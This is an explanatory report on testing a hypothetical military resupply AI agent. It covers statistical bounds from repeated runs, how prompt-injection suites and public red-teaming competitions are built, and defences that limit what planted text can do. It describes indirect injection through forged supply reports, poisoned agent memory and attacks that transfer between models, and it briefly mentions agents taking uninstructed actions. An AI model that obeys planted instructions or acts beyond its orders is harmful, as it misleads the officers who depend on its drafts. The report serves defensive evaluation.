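A perfect score over a few runs is weaker evidence than it looks. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. These results are impressive, especially as GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, but 12 out of 12 is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 22%. Testers should decide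 beforehand how to count interrupted runs, because excluding them afterwards can turn a failed gate into a pass.

### Repeating the same scenarios

All 12 of those runs also used the same simulated network, so they are weak evidence about any other network. The formula for n assumes that the runs are independent. Testers often break this assumption because rerunning an old scenario takes much less work than writing a new one.

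Suppose the brigade writes 30 scenarios and runs each 20 times, and all 600 runs are clean. This may not satisfy the rule, because an agent that handles a scenario well once will probably do so again. Let m be the number of runs per scenario and r the correlation between two runs of the same scenario, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always end the same way. The variance of the average result is then 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be if all the runs were unrelated.

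With m = 20 and r = 0.5, the factor is 10.5, so the 600 runs carry about as much information as 57 independent ones (600/10.5). Putting 57 into the zero-failure rule raises the upper bound on the error rate from 0.5% to about 5%, ten times the brigade's limit.

For example, if one scenario in ten is a trap where the agent errs half the time, its overall error rate is 5%. Thirty scenarios picked at random would include no trap about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ = 0.042), and running each of them 20 times wouldn't reveal one. The calculation with 57 runs is approximate, and a common statistical model with the same correlation gives a bound nearer 3%, which is still six times the limit.

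The brigade cannot estimate r, the correlation between runs, from its clean results. Testers estimate r by comparing how much results differ between scenarios with how much they differ within one, and here all 600 results are the same. An agent could produce 600 clean runs whether its runs were uncorrelated or perfectly correlated. AISI's HiBayES software accounts for the grouping of runs in its statistics, but when no run has failed, the estimates from any such model depend heavily on its users' assumptions.

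Testers therefore have to choose r before the test. They could estimate it from earlier tests in which the agent failed, or measure how a smaller, more common error clusters, such as a wrong arrival time. Serious errors may cluster differently, so a cautious tester would count only the 30 scenarios, which gives a bound of 9.5%. It is usually better to write more scenarios and repeat each one less, but some repeats are still useful because they show how much the agent varies when nothing else changes.

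Users can also make runs correlated. The brigade's limit applies to orders that an officer has approved, so an officer has to review all 598 runs, which takes 15 shifts at 40 drafts a shift. An exhausted officer can miss errors all night. The 195 orders in the nine mission scenarios have the same problem. With no errors in any of them, the bound would be 1.5% if they were independent, but 28% if orders in the same shift always went right or wrong together.

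AISI's scope test also repeated each scenario five times. If the correlation between runs of the same scenario had been 0.5, the roughly 450 runs per model would have been equivalent to about 150 independent runs, and the margin of error on Astra's 29.2% would have grown from about 4 percentage points to 7. The gap between Astra and Sol is large enough to remain clear even with that wider margin. Because the test produced plenty of failures, the team could measure the correlation, which a brigade cannot do if its runs produced no failures.

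### Errors over many steps

The 29,900 steps in 598 runs of 50 steps can't be treated as independent trials, because steps within a run depend on one another even more than repeated runs do. Small errors also add up over a run. If steps were independent, an agent that got 99% of them right would complete only about 61% (0.99⁵⁰) of 50-step runs without a mistake. To complete 99.5% of them without a mistake, it could make only about one error in 10,000 steps.

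That is too pessimistic for an agent that can recover. If the resupply agent requests a road that doesn't exist, the route calculator returns an error message and the agent can try again. If it corrects nine out of ten mistakes before they do harm, the rate of lasting errors falls to 0.1% per step, and about 95% of runs succeed. Errors also spoil fewer runs when they cluster. If a tenth of the runs contain all the errors, at a rate of one step in ten, the average is still 1% per step, but about 90% of runs have no errors.

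Recovery depends on the agent noticing the mistake in time. The software raises no error when the agent reads litres as gallons, and once a convoy has left with the wrong load, correcting the draft won't get the fuel there any sooner. Richard and colleagues cite studies of long tasks in which agents failed because small mistakes accumulated. The brigade should base its gate on complete runs and use the step records to find where the failed ones went wrong. It should also test recovery by planting a wrong stock figure at step 5 and checking whether the agent has corrected it by step 50.

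## How prompt-injection test suites are built

Testers build an injection suite, a repeatable collection of tasks and planted instructions, to measure how often the hypothetical resupply agent would obey an instruction planted in a report.

### Why the attack works

The agent's model receives one long text made up of the standing instructions, then the officer's request, then whatever the tools return, including remarks that a sergeant typed into a supply report. Markers show where each part begins, but they are part of the same text. The model is trained to give some parts more weight than others, but no software enforces this.

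Databases once had a similar problem, when attackers typed commands into web forms that expected a name. Programmers could stop them by sending the program's command to the database separately from the user's input. A language model has no such separate channel. Training has made models much harder to fool, but OpenAI admitted last December that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

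The brigade can't tell the agent to ignore every instruction in a report, because some are requests the agent has to deal with, such as when a unit that has moved asks for its fuel at the new position. The agent therefore has to work out who may ask for what, which it may not be able to do from the text alone.

In a direct injection, the person typing to the agent tries to override its standing instructions, as when an officer tells the resupply agent to skip the stock check. In an indirect injection, an outsider plants the injected text in something the agent reads while working for an honest user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines jailbreaks as prompts designed to get around a model's refusal training and obtain harmful help. The user who jailbreaks a model wants the harmful result, whereas the user of a hijacked agent is usually a victim.

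A model can do well against prompt injection and badly against malicious requests from its users. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched or beat its predecessor, Opus 5, on every injection test the company reports. But when acting as an agent, it refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in the comparison.

An agent's memory can delay the effect of an attack. Suppose the resupply agent copies a forged remark into its notes file on Monday. On Thursday, it relies on those notes and gives another officer a bad draft, even though every report that night is genuine. Testers call this poisoned memory. In ordinary tests they should reset the notes after every run, but they will miss this attack if they always do so. The suite therefore needs some cases in which the agent reads the planted text in one session and works from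 its notes in the next.

### The parts of a test case

A test case has five parts. In this one, the attacker controls the seventh unit's reporting account and wants the third unit's fuel.

| Part | What it settles | For the invented resupply agent |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The tools and data the agent works with | Copies of the six tools, 12 units and their registered delivery points |
| User's task | The honest request | Draft tonight's convoy orders |
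| Place of the planted text | What the attacker can write to | The remarks in the seventh unit's report |
| Attacker's goal | The action that counts as a successful attack | The third unit's fuel goes to a crossroads that the attacker has chosen |
| Automatic check | How software recognises success | Compare the destination in the saved draft with the third unit's delivery point |

The check uses the saved draft rather than the agent's account of what it did. A model judge would be risky here because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. For this reason, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses ordinary software checks in the injection suite of the same name.

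This case is easy to score because no unit may redirect another unit's fuel. A forged report that moves its own unit's delivery point is harder to score, and probably more realistic, because real units move often. The brigade would first need a rule, such as accepting a new location only after the officer has confirmed it by radio. The check could then look for that confirmation in the log.

Each attacked case also needs comparison cases. Testers run the same reports without the planted text, and a version in which a unit genuinely asks to move its delivery point. They should also give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary order, because if it can't redirect a convoy when the officer asks, its failure to do so for the attacker isn't evidence that it resisted the attack. AgentDojo includes this check, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*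 (2026).

The agent also has to read the planted text. Suppose it opens the forged report in 40 of 100 cases and obeys in 10 of those 40. The attack success rate is 10%, but the agent obeyed in 25% of the cases where it saw the attack. This gap can be large when an agent picks its own sources. To reduce it, AgentDojo records the tool calls that each task requires, which lets testers put the text where the agent will look. Anthropic selects its browser test environments so that the model always sees the attack.

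Finally, testers have to decide whether an attack must stay hidden to count as successful. In a large public competition on indirect injection, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026) generally counted an attack only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no hint of it. That standard makes sense for the officer with forty drafts, who sees little except the final answer. But the brigade should count every changed destination as a failure and record separately whether the draft contained a warning, because a tired officer may miss the warning.

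### Three measures, and why one is not enough

AgentDojo reports three measures, which have become the usual ones. Task success without attack is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes. Task success under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task without doing anything for the attacker. The attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker achieves their goal.

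Suppose the brigade writes 50 resupply tasks and combines each with four attacker goals, which makes 200 attacked cases. It then compares four invented agents:

| Agent | Task success without attack | Task success under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every task | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stops work when any report looks suspicious | 92% | 15% | 0% |
| Follows most instructions it reads | 94% | 58% | 36% |
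| Usually ignores planted text | 92% | 86% | 3% |

The first two agents tie for best if judged by attack success rate alone. The first is useless because it drafts no orders. The second performs very well when there is no attack, but an enemy with one stolen account could halt the brigade's resupply by filing a suspicious report every evening. Only task success under attack reveals that problem. The fourth agent is the only one worth considering, even though it obeyed the attacker in six cases.

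An agent can also resist an attack because it is too incompetent to carry out the attacker's task. In 2024 Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that weaker models often failed at the task even when the injection had worked on them. That pattern may no longer hold. Dziemian and colleagues compared 13 models in a competition and found a weak tendency for more capable models to be safer, but it was not statistically significant, and the sample was too small to settle the matter. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more than capability.

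### AgentDojo and its successors

AgentDojo simulates four settings: an office suite, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Its first version had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. It combined every task with every goal in the same setting, so the number of cases was

40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629.

This design makes it easy to add many cases, since one new attacker goal in the office suite adds 40. But those 40 cases share a goal and may share a weakness, so they provide less information than 40 unrelated cases would. The same is true of repeated runs of one scenario.

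The 2024 results are mainly of historical interest. Models completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack, and attacks succeeded against the best agents less than 25% of the time. Adding a separate program to detect injections cut the attack success rate to 8%. Most models' task success fell by 10 to 25 percentage points under attack, so attackers often did damage without achieving their goal.

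AgentDojo has since grown to more than 900 combinations, and later suites test other kinds of agent. OS-Harm and WASP, both from 2025, attack agents that operate a computer through its screen. AgentDyn, from 2026, has longer tasks in shopping, software development and daily life, and some of its outside instructions are helpful, according to *StepGuard* (2026), which uses it to test a safety filter.

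Helpful instructions matter in a suite because, if every outside instruction is hostile, an agent can score well by ignoring them all. In a brigade, the same agent would ignore a unit's message that it had moved and send fuel to the position the unit left yesterday.

### The public competitions

Gray Swan, an AI security company, recruits members of the public to attack agents for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, whose sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute and several leading developers. The competition covered 44 scenarios and 22 models. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 of those made an agent break its rules.

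That is about 3.4% of attempts, but the paper reports an overall attack success rate of 12.7% because it divides successes by user sessions, and one session presumably often contained several attempts. A commander comparing two suites should therefore ask what counts as an attack in each.

The most useful result for agents is that indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. For forbidden actions, such as misusing a tool, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. Participants chose their own methods, so this wasn't a controlled comparison, but the nearly ninefold gap for forbidden actions is hard to dismiss. An agent that resists a hostile user may still be an easy target for someone who can add text to the sources it reads.

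Dziemian and colleagues report a competition limited to indirect injection, in which 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. About 3.2% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Participants asked for a verdict on only 67,634 attempts, and 12.8% of those succeeded. The paper's headline rates are based on all attempts and range from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, participants found at least one working attack in 13 of 37 scenarios.

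Those scenarios are a good model for a military suite because the harmful action resembles the agent's normal work. In one, an email assistant looks for urgent messages, and the attacker wants it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Misfiling a message probably won't set off an alarm, though emailing a stranger during a search might. The resupply agent's changed destination is similarly easy to miss.

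Participants could read the whole conversation up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas a real adversary would have to discover both. But each attack had to work within a single turn of the agent. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. Most of the models also ran with their step-by-step reasoning turned off, which may have affected the results.

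*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six editions of the competition between late 2025 and August 2026. It also describes a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on agents as companies ship them. These agents are closer than a bare model to what a brigade would field.

### Scores of the 2026 models

Prompt-injection test suites quickly become too easy for new models. Gray Swan turned the attacks from its spring 2025 competition into a benchmark, and Anthropic has already stopped reporting results on it because Claude models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests for the same reason.

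Both companies now report results on attacks from the newer competition series. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. A single attempt against Claude Opus 5 had a 0.2% chance of success, and an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance within 15 attempts was 5.5% for the older Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

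OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from two rounds of the competition. Within 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for Sol. On a different set of attacks, the rate was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 20.0% for Sol, so the Astra and Opus 5 rates are not directly comparable. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's, and Astra's was roughly a third, which suggests that Opus 5 is more robust than Astra. However, Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, while OpenAI tested a version of Astra with its safeguards on. Only a test on the same attacks with comparable safeguards could confirm the difference.

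Anthropic also tested Opus 5 against attackers who refine their methods over many attempts. These results are for the model with extended reasoning turned on:

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken at least once | Scenarios broken with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
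| Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The first two rows have almost the same success rate per attempt, but the weaknesses behind them are very different. In computer use, 0.54% is about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one scenario, which a developer could study and perhaps fix. In coding, about 45 successes were spread over 13 scenarios, nearly a third of those tested. A brigade should therefore ask for both the success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

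The browser row has the most encouraging result. The safeguards in that test include one program that inspects incoming text and another that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to defeat both. The result applies to Anthropic's own product, Claude Cowork. A contractor who builds a resupply agent on the same model through a different system doesn't automatically get those safeguards, and would have to test whatever replaces them.

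These scores date from July to September 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists newer flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so a brigade choosing a model now should look for results on those.

### What a military suite has to add

None of these suites contains a supply report, so the brigade would have to write its own attack cases even with a shared harness like Mystic Depot.

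Forged field reports are the obvious place to start. They should look like real reports and arrive at the usual times, since an attacker with a stolen account can copy old ones. Some should contain planted instructions and others only false facts. An agent can be good at ignoring planted instructions and still accept a false report that a full water tank is empty. The two types should be scored separately so the brigade can tell which weakness the agent has.

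Attackers can inject text more easily through open-source intelligence, such as news sites and social media, because they don't have to steal an account. The resupply agent can't read the web, but a commander might later let it check local news for road closures. Anyone able to post about a closed bridge could then put text in front of the agent, so the brigade should rerun its injection suite before granting that permission.

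Messages from allies are difficult in another way, because many contain legitimate requests. An allied battalion may ask for fuel in another language or format, under an agreement the agent has never seen. The suite needs both real and forged requests, and a written list of what each sender may ask for. Without that list, testers can't tell whether an agent that complied was hijacked or was fulfilling a legitimate request.

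*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) groups planted intelligence, false sensor data and indirect injection together because all three can distort how an agent interprets a genuine order. It proposes a pre-deployment test in which operators write down what their instructions mean and a red team manipulates the surrounding information. Testers then score how far the agent's interpretation departs from the intended one, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). They subtract the average from 1, so a higher final score means closer agreement.

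Writing down the intended meaning first is a good idea, but the average score is a poor basis for a gate. An agent that reads 99 of 100 orders perfectly but misreads the other and sends a convoy to the enemy still scores at least 0.99. The brigade would do better to count each serious misreading as a failure.

Prompt-injection tests of classified tools are hard to staff. Public competitions work because hundreds of strangers can attempt attacks, and the Pentagon can't show strangers a classified database. It could build unclassified copies for the public, but attackers might then miss weaknesses that depend on the real tools. A small team with security clearances may be enough to find serious problems, though an adversary may also need only one skilled attacker. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, one person contributed a family of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked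 in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

The Pentagon has piloted crowdsourced testing in military medicine, with clinicians and health analysts looking for faults in chatbots that summarise clinical notes or give medical advice. People who type questions into a chatbot mostly test its answers, and perhaps its resistance to direct injection. They test indirect injection only if someone has planted text in the notes that the chatbot reads. An equivalent exercise for the resupply agent would pair logistics sergeants, who know what a believable remark looks like, with testers who know how to attack a model.

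## What a good score on an injection suite does and does not show

Suppose a contractor improves the hypothetical resupply agent until the attack succeeds in only one of the brigade's 200 attacked cases, an attack success rate of 0.5%. The contractor argues that the agent is safe to field because so few attacks succeeded.

That argument has five premises. The enemy's attacks must resemble those in the suite, and the enemy must not adapt them. The relevant risk must be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, rather than the chance that one of many does. The agent in service must have the same tools and data as the tested agent, and the suite's attacker goals must cover the harms the brigade cares about. If any of these premises is false, the agent may be unsafe even though the testers measured the 0.5% correctly.

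### Attacks designed for the target

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, published an experiment on how well the success rates of old attacks predict those of new ones. The institute ran AgentDojo on an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models, and the best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from the institute and its British counterpart then designed attacks for this model, developing them on some of the office tasks and testing them on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, according to the institute's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*.

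CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the same institute under a later name. Its parent standards agency, NIST (2025), announced plans for the change that June. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The model was the same in both tests. The 11% reflected real progress, since the model resisted known attacks much better than the previous version did, but that score was a poor guide to how it would handle new ones. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, messaging and banking settings, although the red-teamers had developed them only on office tasks. An enemy may therefore not need to know exactly how the brigade's tools work.

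Models have improved a lot since then, so the 81% can't be used to predict how a current agent would do. But later work with CAISI gives another reason to distrust a fixed set of attacks. After the indirect-injection competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded against each of the others 44% to 81% of the time, while those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest, had a 0% success rate against Opus 4.5. Participants sometimes adapted an attack from one model to another, which may have inflated the 44% to 81% figures.

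CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* highlights that attacks developed on robust models transfer to weaker ones more readily than the reverse. If the brigade builds its suite from attacks that worked on weak models, a strong model will score very well whatever its own weaknesses are. An enemy can develop attacks on the most robust model it can rent, then use them on a weaker agent it has never seen.

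*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attackers who adapted to 12 recent defences beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although the attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero.

Those attackers had considerable resources, and an enemy with one stolen reporting account would get less feedback. The agent's drafts go only to the officer, so the enemy might have to watch a road to learn whether an attack had worked. But the enemy can do much of the practice elsewhere, because the models on GenAI.mil are commercial products. Practice need not be expensive either, since the competition's total prize pool was $40,000 and participants kept finding successful attacks at a roughly steady rate.

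*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmarks with fixed attacks can create a false sense of security. One remedy is to keep inviting people to find new attacks, as the competition series does. CAISSI is now a partner in the series, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

### Repeated attempts

An enemy with one stolen account gets two attempts a day, one for each supply report. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

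1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Those attempts would take 100 days with one account, or 20 days with five. The brigade also has only one success to estimate the rate from, so the true rate could be as high as about 2.4%, in which case at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

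The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance and that no attempt affects another. CAISI's 2025 experiment and Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 both departed from it:

| Test | Attempts on each target | Average success per attempt | Prediction of the formula | Targets broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, five attacker goals | 25 | 57% | Almost 100% | 80% on average |
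| Opus 5, coding scenarios | 200 | 0.56% | 67% | 33% |
| Opus 5, computer-use scenarios | 200 | 0.54% | 66% | 7% |

The predictions are too high because an average hides differences between targets. Repeating an attack does little to raise the chance of success on targets where it nearly always or almost never works.

In an extreme case, planted text always works in one of 200 scenarios and never in the other 199, so the average success rate is 0.5%. An enemy stuck in one scenario picked at random has a 0.5% chance of success, however often they try, while an enemy who can try every scenario once is certain to succeed. The formula gives 63% for 200 attempts in both cases, so the brigade should work out which reports and kinds of order one stolen account could affect, and test each separately.

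An enemy can also reuse an attack that has worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. If an attack redirects one convoy, the enemy's chance of redirecting another the next evening by repeating it may be closer to 50% than to 0.5%.

But a failed attempt may expose the stolen account. If 2% of failures led the brigade to shut the account, the enemy would get an attack through before losing the account about one time in five, since 0.5/(0.5 + 2) = 0.2. If 10% did, the enemy would succeed about one time in 20. Noticing failed attacks can therefore protect the brigade as much as a better model would.

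### Different tools and missing goals

The attack success rate also depends on how the agent uses its tools. In the competition, 8.9% of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded when it called tools directly and 16.2% when it operated a computer through its screen. For Opus 4.5, the rates were 0.6% and 1.1%. If the brigade tested its agent with database queries and later let it operate an old logistics program through its screen, the rate might double.

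Models may resist injections better when the material is familiar. Coding scenarios had the lowest overall attack success rate, 2.51%, compared with 4.82% for direct tool use. Dziemian and colleagues suggest this may be because they built the coding scenarios from authentic transcripts, which resemble what models see in safety training. Military supply reports are probably less familiar to a commercial model.

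Even a setting that saves time can affect the score. In the reruns, attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 30% of the time when it reasoned step by step and 35% of the time when it did not. An office that turned off reasoning to get faster drafts would be using a different configuration from the one tested. Richard and colleagues add that other agents may join a system after certification, and an injection suite for the original agent would not cover them.

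The choice of attacker goals is just as important. CAISI's average attack success rate of 57% combined five goals, from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's largest files. The file theft succeeded less often than average but would do far more damage. Running a malicious program succeeded often and could enable further attacks.

One injection succeeded in the brigade's 200 cases, an overall rate of 0.5%. Only 50 of those cases tested the same attack goal, so the rate for that goal is 2%. If the goal is redirecting ammunition, the lower overall rate is not very reassuring.

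The suite also can't measure how often an attack would succeed if its goal isn't in the suite. When CAISI added three kinds of attack goal to AgentDojo (running an attacker's program, copying whole collections of data and sending personalised phishing emails), the agent frequently followed the injected instructions. For the resupply agent, a missing goal might be to copy its notes into the remarks on a convoy order. The notes could reveal which units are about to run short of fuel, even though the convoy would still go to the right place.

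Incident records may not fill this gap. In October 2026 NIST and two American security agencies published practices for handling incidents in AI training and evaluation. They define a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's controls. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, actions caused by prompt injection count as instructed. This distinction helps identify agents that exceed their orders on their own. But if a headquarters counted only control incidents, its total would leave out any convoys that an enemy redirected through prompt injection.

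### What a suite can establish

A suite is still worth running, partly because a bad result can be enough to reject an agent. If known attacks redirect convoys in 72 of 200 cases, the commander doesn't need to guess how a clever enemy would adapt. The testers should first check that the failures are real, since CAISI found and fixed several bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios.

A fixed suite is also good at catching regressions. If the contractor changes the agent and successful attacks rise from one to nine in the same 200 cases, the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. New attacks would make that comparison harder, so the brigade needs some cases that stay the same and others that change.

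Suites can also help rank candidates. The models' ranking stayed largely stable throughout the competition, and Opus 4.5 was the most robust both there and in the reruns. Positions near the bottom were less reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the worst model in the competition, did better than Qwen3 VL and Nova 1 Premier in the reruns. CAISI has also reported that China's DeepSeek models are easier to hijack than leading American ones. A brigade choosing a model could use such a result to rule out weak candidates before it writes its own tests.

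Red-teamers who find no successful attack can support a stronger claim if they describe their effort, for example that four skilled people who knew the defences spent two weeks on copies of the real tools. The claim is still limited to that effort, and hours or attempts alone don't describe it adequately. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of attack that worked across several models, and four of those families each came entirely from a single person. The test report should therefore record the testers' experience and access.

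A good score on an injection suite becomes less reliable evidence of security as attackers learn. Cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand recommend introducing agents gradually and reassessing them continuously against changing threats. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the guidance covers defence as well as critical infrastructure.

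### Limiting what planted text can influence

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that developers will ever eliminate prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, its technical director for platforms research, David C, bases this doubt on models' lack of an internal boundary between instructions and data. He therefore advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and buyers to be wary of products that claim to "stop" them. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model.

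David C recommends that when a model reads something from a party, its permissions drop to that party's. He credits this rule to a discussion between two programmers. Under it, the resupply agent could do only what the seventh unit may do while it reads that unit's remarks, such as ask for the unit's own fuel.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, uses ordinary software to impose limits of this kind. One model, the planner, receives the officer's request but none of the reports, and writes the plan as a short program. The program might read each report, extract the fuel quantity, look up the unit's delivery point in a register and save a draft. A second model, which has no tools, extracts the quantity from the remarks, and the program passes it along without giving it to the planner.

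Before each tool call, the software checks where its values came from, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes. The brigade could require that destinations come only from the register, which the agent cannot edit. An attacker might still fool the second model, but no wording in the remarks could redirect the third unit's fuel, because the software would refuse the draft.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains how labels make such checks possible. Anything derived from untrusted data is also labelled untrusted. A document that combines two sources may go only to people who can read both. If officers A, B and C may read the stock list and B, C and D may read the notes file, only B and C may receive a draft based on both. This would help keep the agent's notes away from an enemy.

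Such designs can provide a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the attacker words the text, if the labels and rules are right. They also make the agent less useful. Kolluri and colleagues report that earlier designs completed up to 30% fewer AgentDojo tasks. They consider the comparison unfair because the protected agents had to work without human approval, while the unprotected ones effectively had as much approval as they needed.

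Their team, mostly from Microsoft, therefore measured how many tasks four designs could complete with no human approval. These are the results with OpenAI's older o3-mini model:

| Design | When a person has to approve | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | Before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Basic agent with labels | Only when an action breaks a rule | 35.5% |
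| FIDES, which hides untrusted text from the planner until the planner asks for it | Only when an action breaks a rule | 50.1% |
| Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the rules | When an action breaks a rule, or to vouch for a document | 59.1% |

No attack succeeded against these designs on AgentDojo, but that result rests on the assumption that a person would stop every hijacked action submitted for approval, which the resupply officer might not do at the end of a night shift. With Prudentia, a person can vouch once for an email containing ten jobs instead of approving each job. This reduces ten interruptions to one, but a single careless approval can then let all ten jobs through.

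On WASP's simulated websites, attacks diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site. They never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. However, the assigned tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent didn't have to base any decision on the untrusted text. The resupply agent does have to, because its job is to act on the reports it reads.

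The defense may reduce an agent's performance more on tasks where plans have to change. Xiang and colleagues point out that CaMeL's plan stays fixed once the planner has written it, so even a routine software error can break the task. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan, so the benchmark barely measures this weakness. If a unit reports a closed bridge, the resupply agent needs a new route, but letting it replan also gives untrusted text more influence. Xiang and colleagues propose having a model judge such changes from a few structured facts. The model might receive the bridge's number and the reporting unit's name, but never the full remarks.

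Attackers can also succeed without breaking a defense's rules. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes a guard that blocks tool calls when it can trace a suspicious value to untrusted text. On AgentDojo runs with the older model GPT-4o, the guard cut the attack success rate from 47.7% to 11.1%, with only one fewer ordinary task completed. In the attacks that still succeeded, every value in the tool call was legitimate, so the guard had nothing to flag. The test replayed recorded runs, in which attackers could not adapt to the guard, so the attack success rate could be higher against a real enemy.

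For the brigade, the equivalent is a forged report in which the seventh unit asks for 9,000 gallons when it needs 2,000. The unit is allowed to request fuel, and the quantity comes from the proper field. CaMeL and FIDES also depend on the user and the tools being trustworthy, so they do not protect against someone who has stolen the officer's account. They also do not stop the agent from confusing gallons and litres.

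The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from an industry body for AI developers, argues that fixed rules must be combined with defences that can reason. The forged fuel request supports that view, since checking where a number came from does not establish whether it is true. But a model's judgement cannot replace limits on its permissions. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST considers "guardrails alone" insufficient and wants to separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try.

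### A claim the gate could accept

The brigade could combine a fixed limit with a stated red-team effort. With invented figures, the claim might be:

In the configuration tested on 3 November, text in one unit's report cannot change where another unit's supplies go, because the software takes every destination from a register that the agent cannot edit. Two engineers who did not build the software checked it. Four experienced testers who knew the design then made 3,000 attempts over ten working days, using copies of all six tools, and failed to redirect another unit's supplies. They did inflate the reporting unit's own fuel request, so the software now holds any request more than 20% above that unit's recent average until the officer confirms it by radio. The testers then repeated their attempts and could not get a request above that limit through without confirmation. The claim does not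 cover false requests within the 20% margin, the theft of an officer's account or ordinary mistakes by the agent. It expires after 90 days, or earlier if anyone changes the model, instructions, tools, permissions or data sources.

This protection would cause delays. A unit that moved at two in the morning would have to wait for the officer to update the register, and a unit entering combat would need radio confirmation for its extra fuel. The commander would have to decide whether those delays are acceptable, and whether the brigade can tolerate losing 20% of a fuel request to a forged report. If it can't, staff should set the fuel quantities themselves and let the agent plan only the routes.

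## What counts as drift in a fielded agent

In the hypothetical example, the brigade's claim about its resupply agent expires if anyone changes the model, instructions, tools, permissions or data sources. Other things can change without anyone modifying the agent, such as when units move, the notes file grows or officers get used to the drafts. Any such change counts as drift if it may make the test evidence unrepresentative. This includes changes in how the officer works, because the 0.5% limit applies to the orders the officer approves.

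### Four kinds of change

Let x be an input, such as a supply report, and let y be the correct answer, here the order a fully informed officer would write. P(x) describes how common each kind of report is, and P(y|x) is the probability that a particular order is correct for a given report. Either distribution can change while the other stays the same. The agent's draft for a given report can also change, and so can what the officer does with the draft.

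| What changes | For the invented resupply agent |
|---|---|
| The inputs, P(x) | More reports arrive without a unit of measure |
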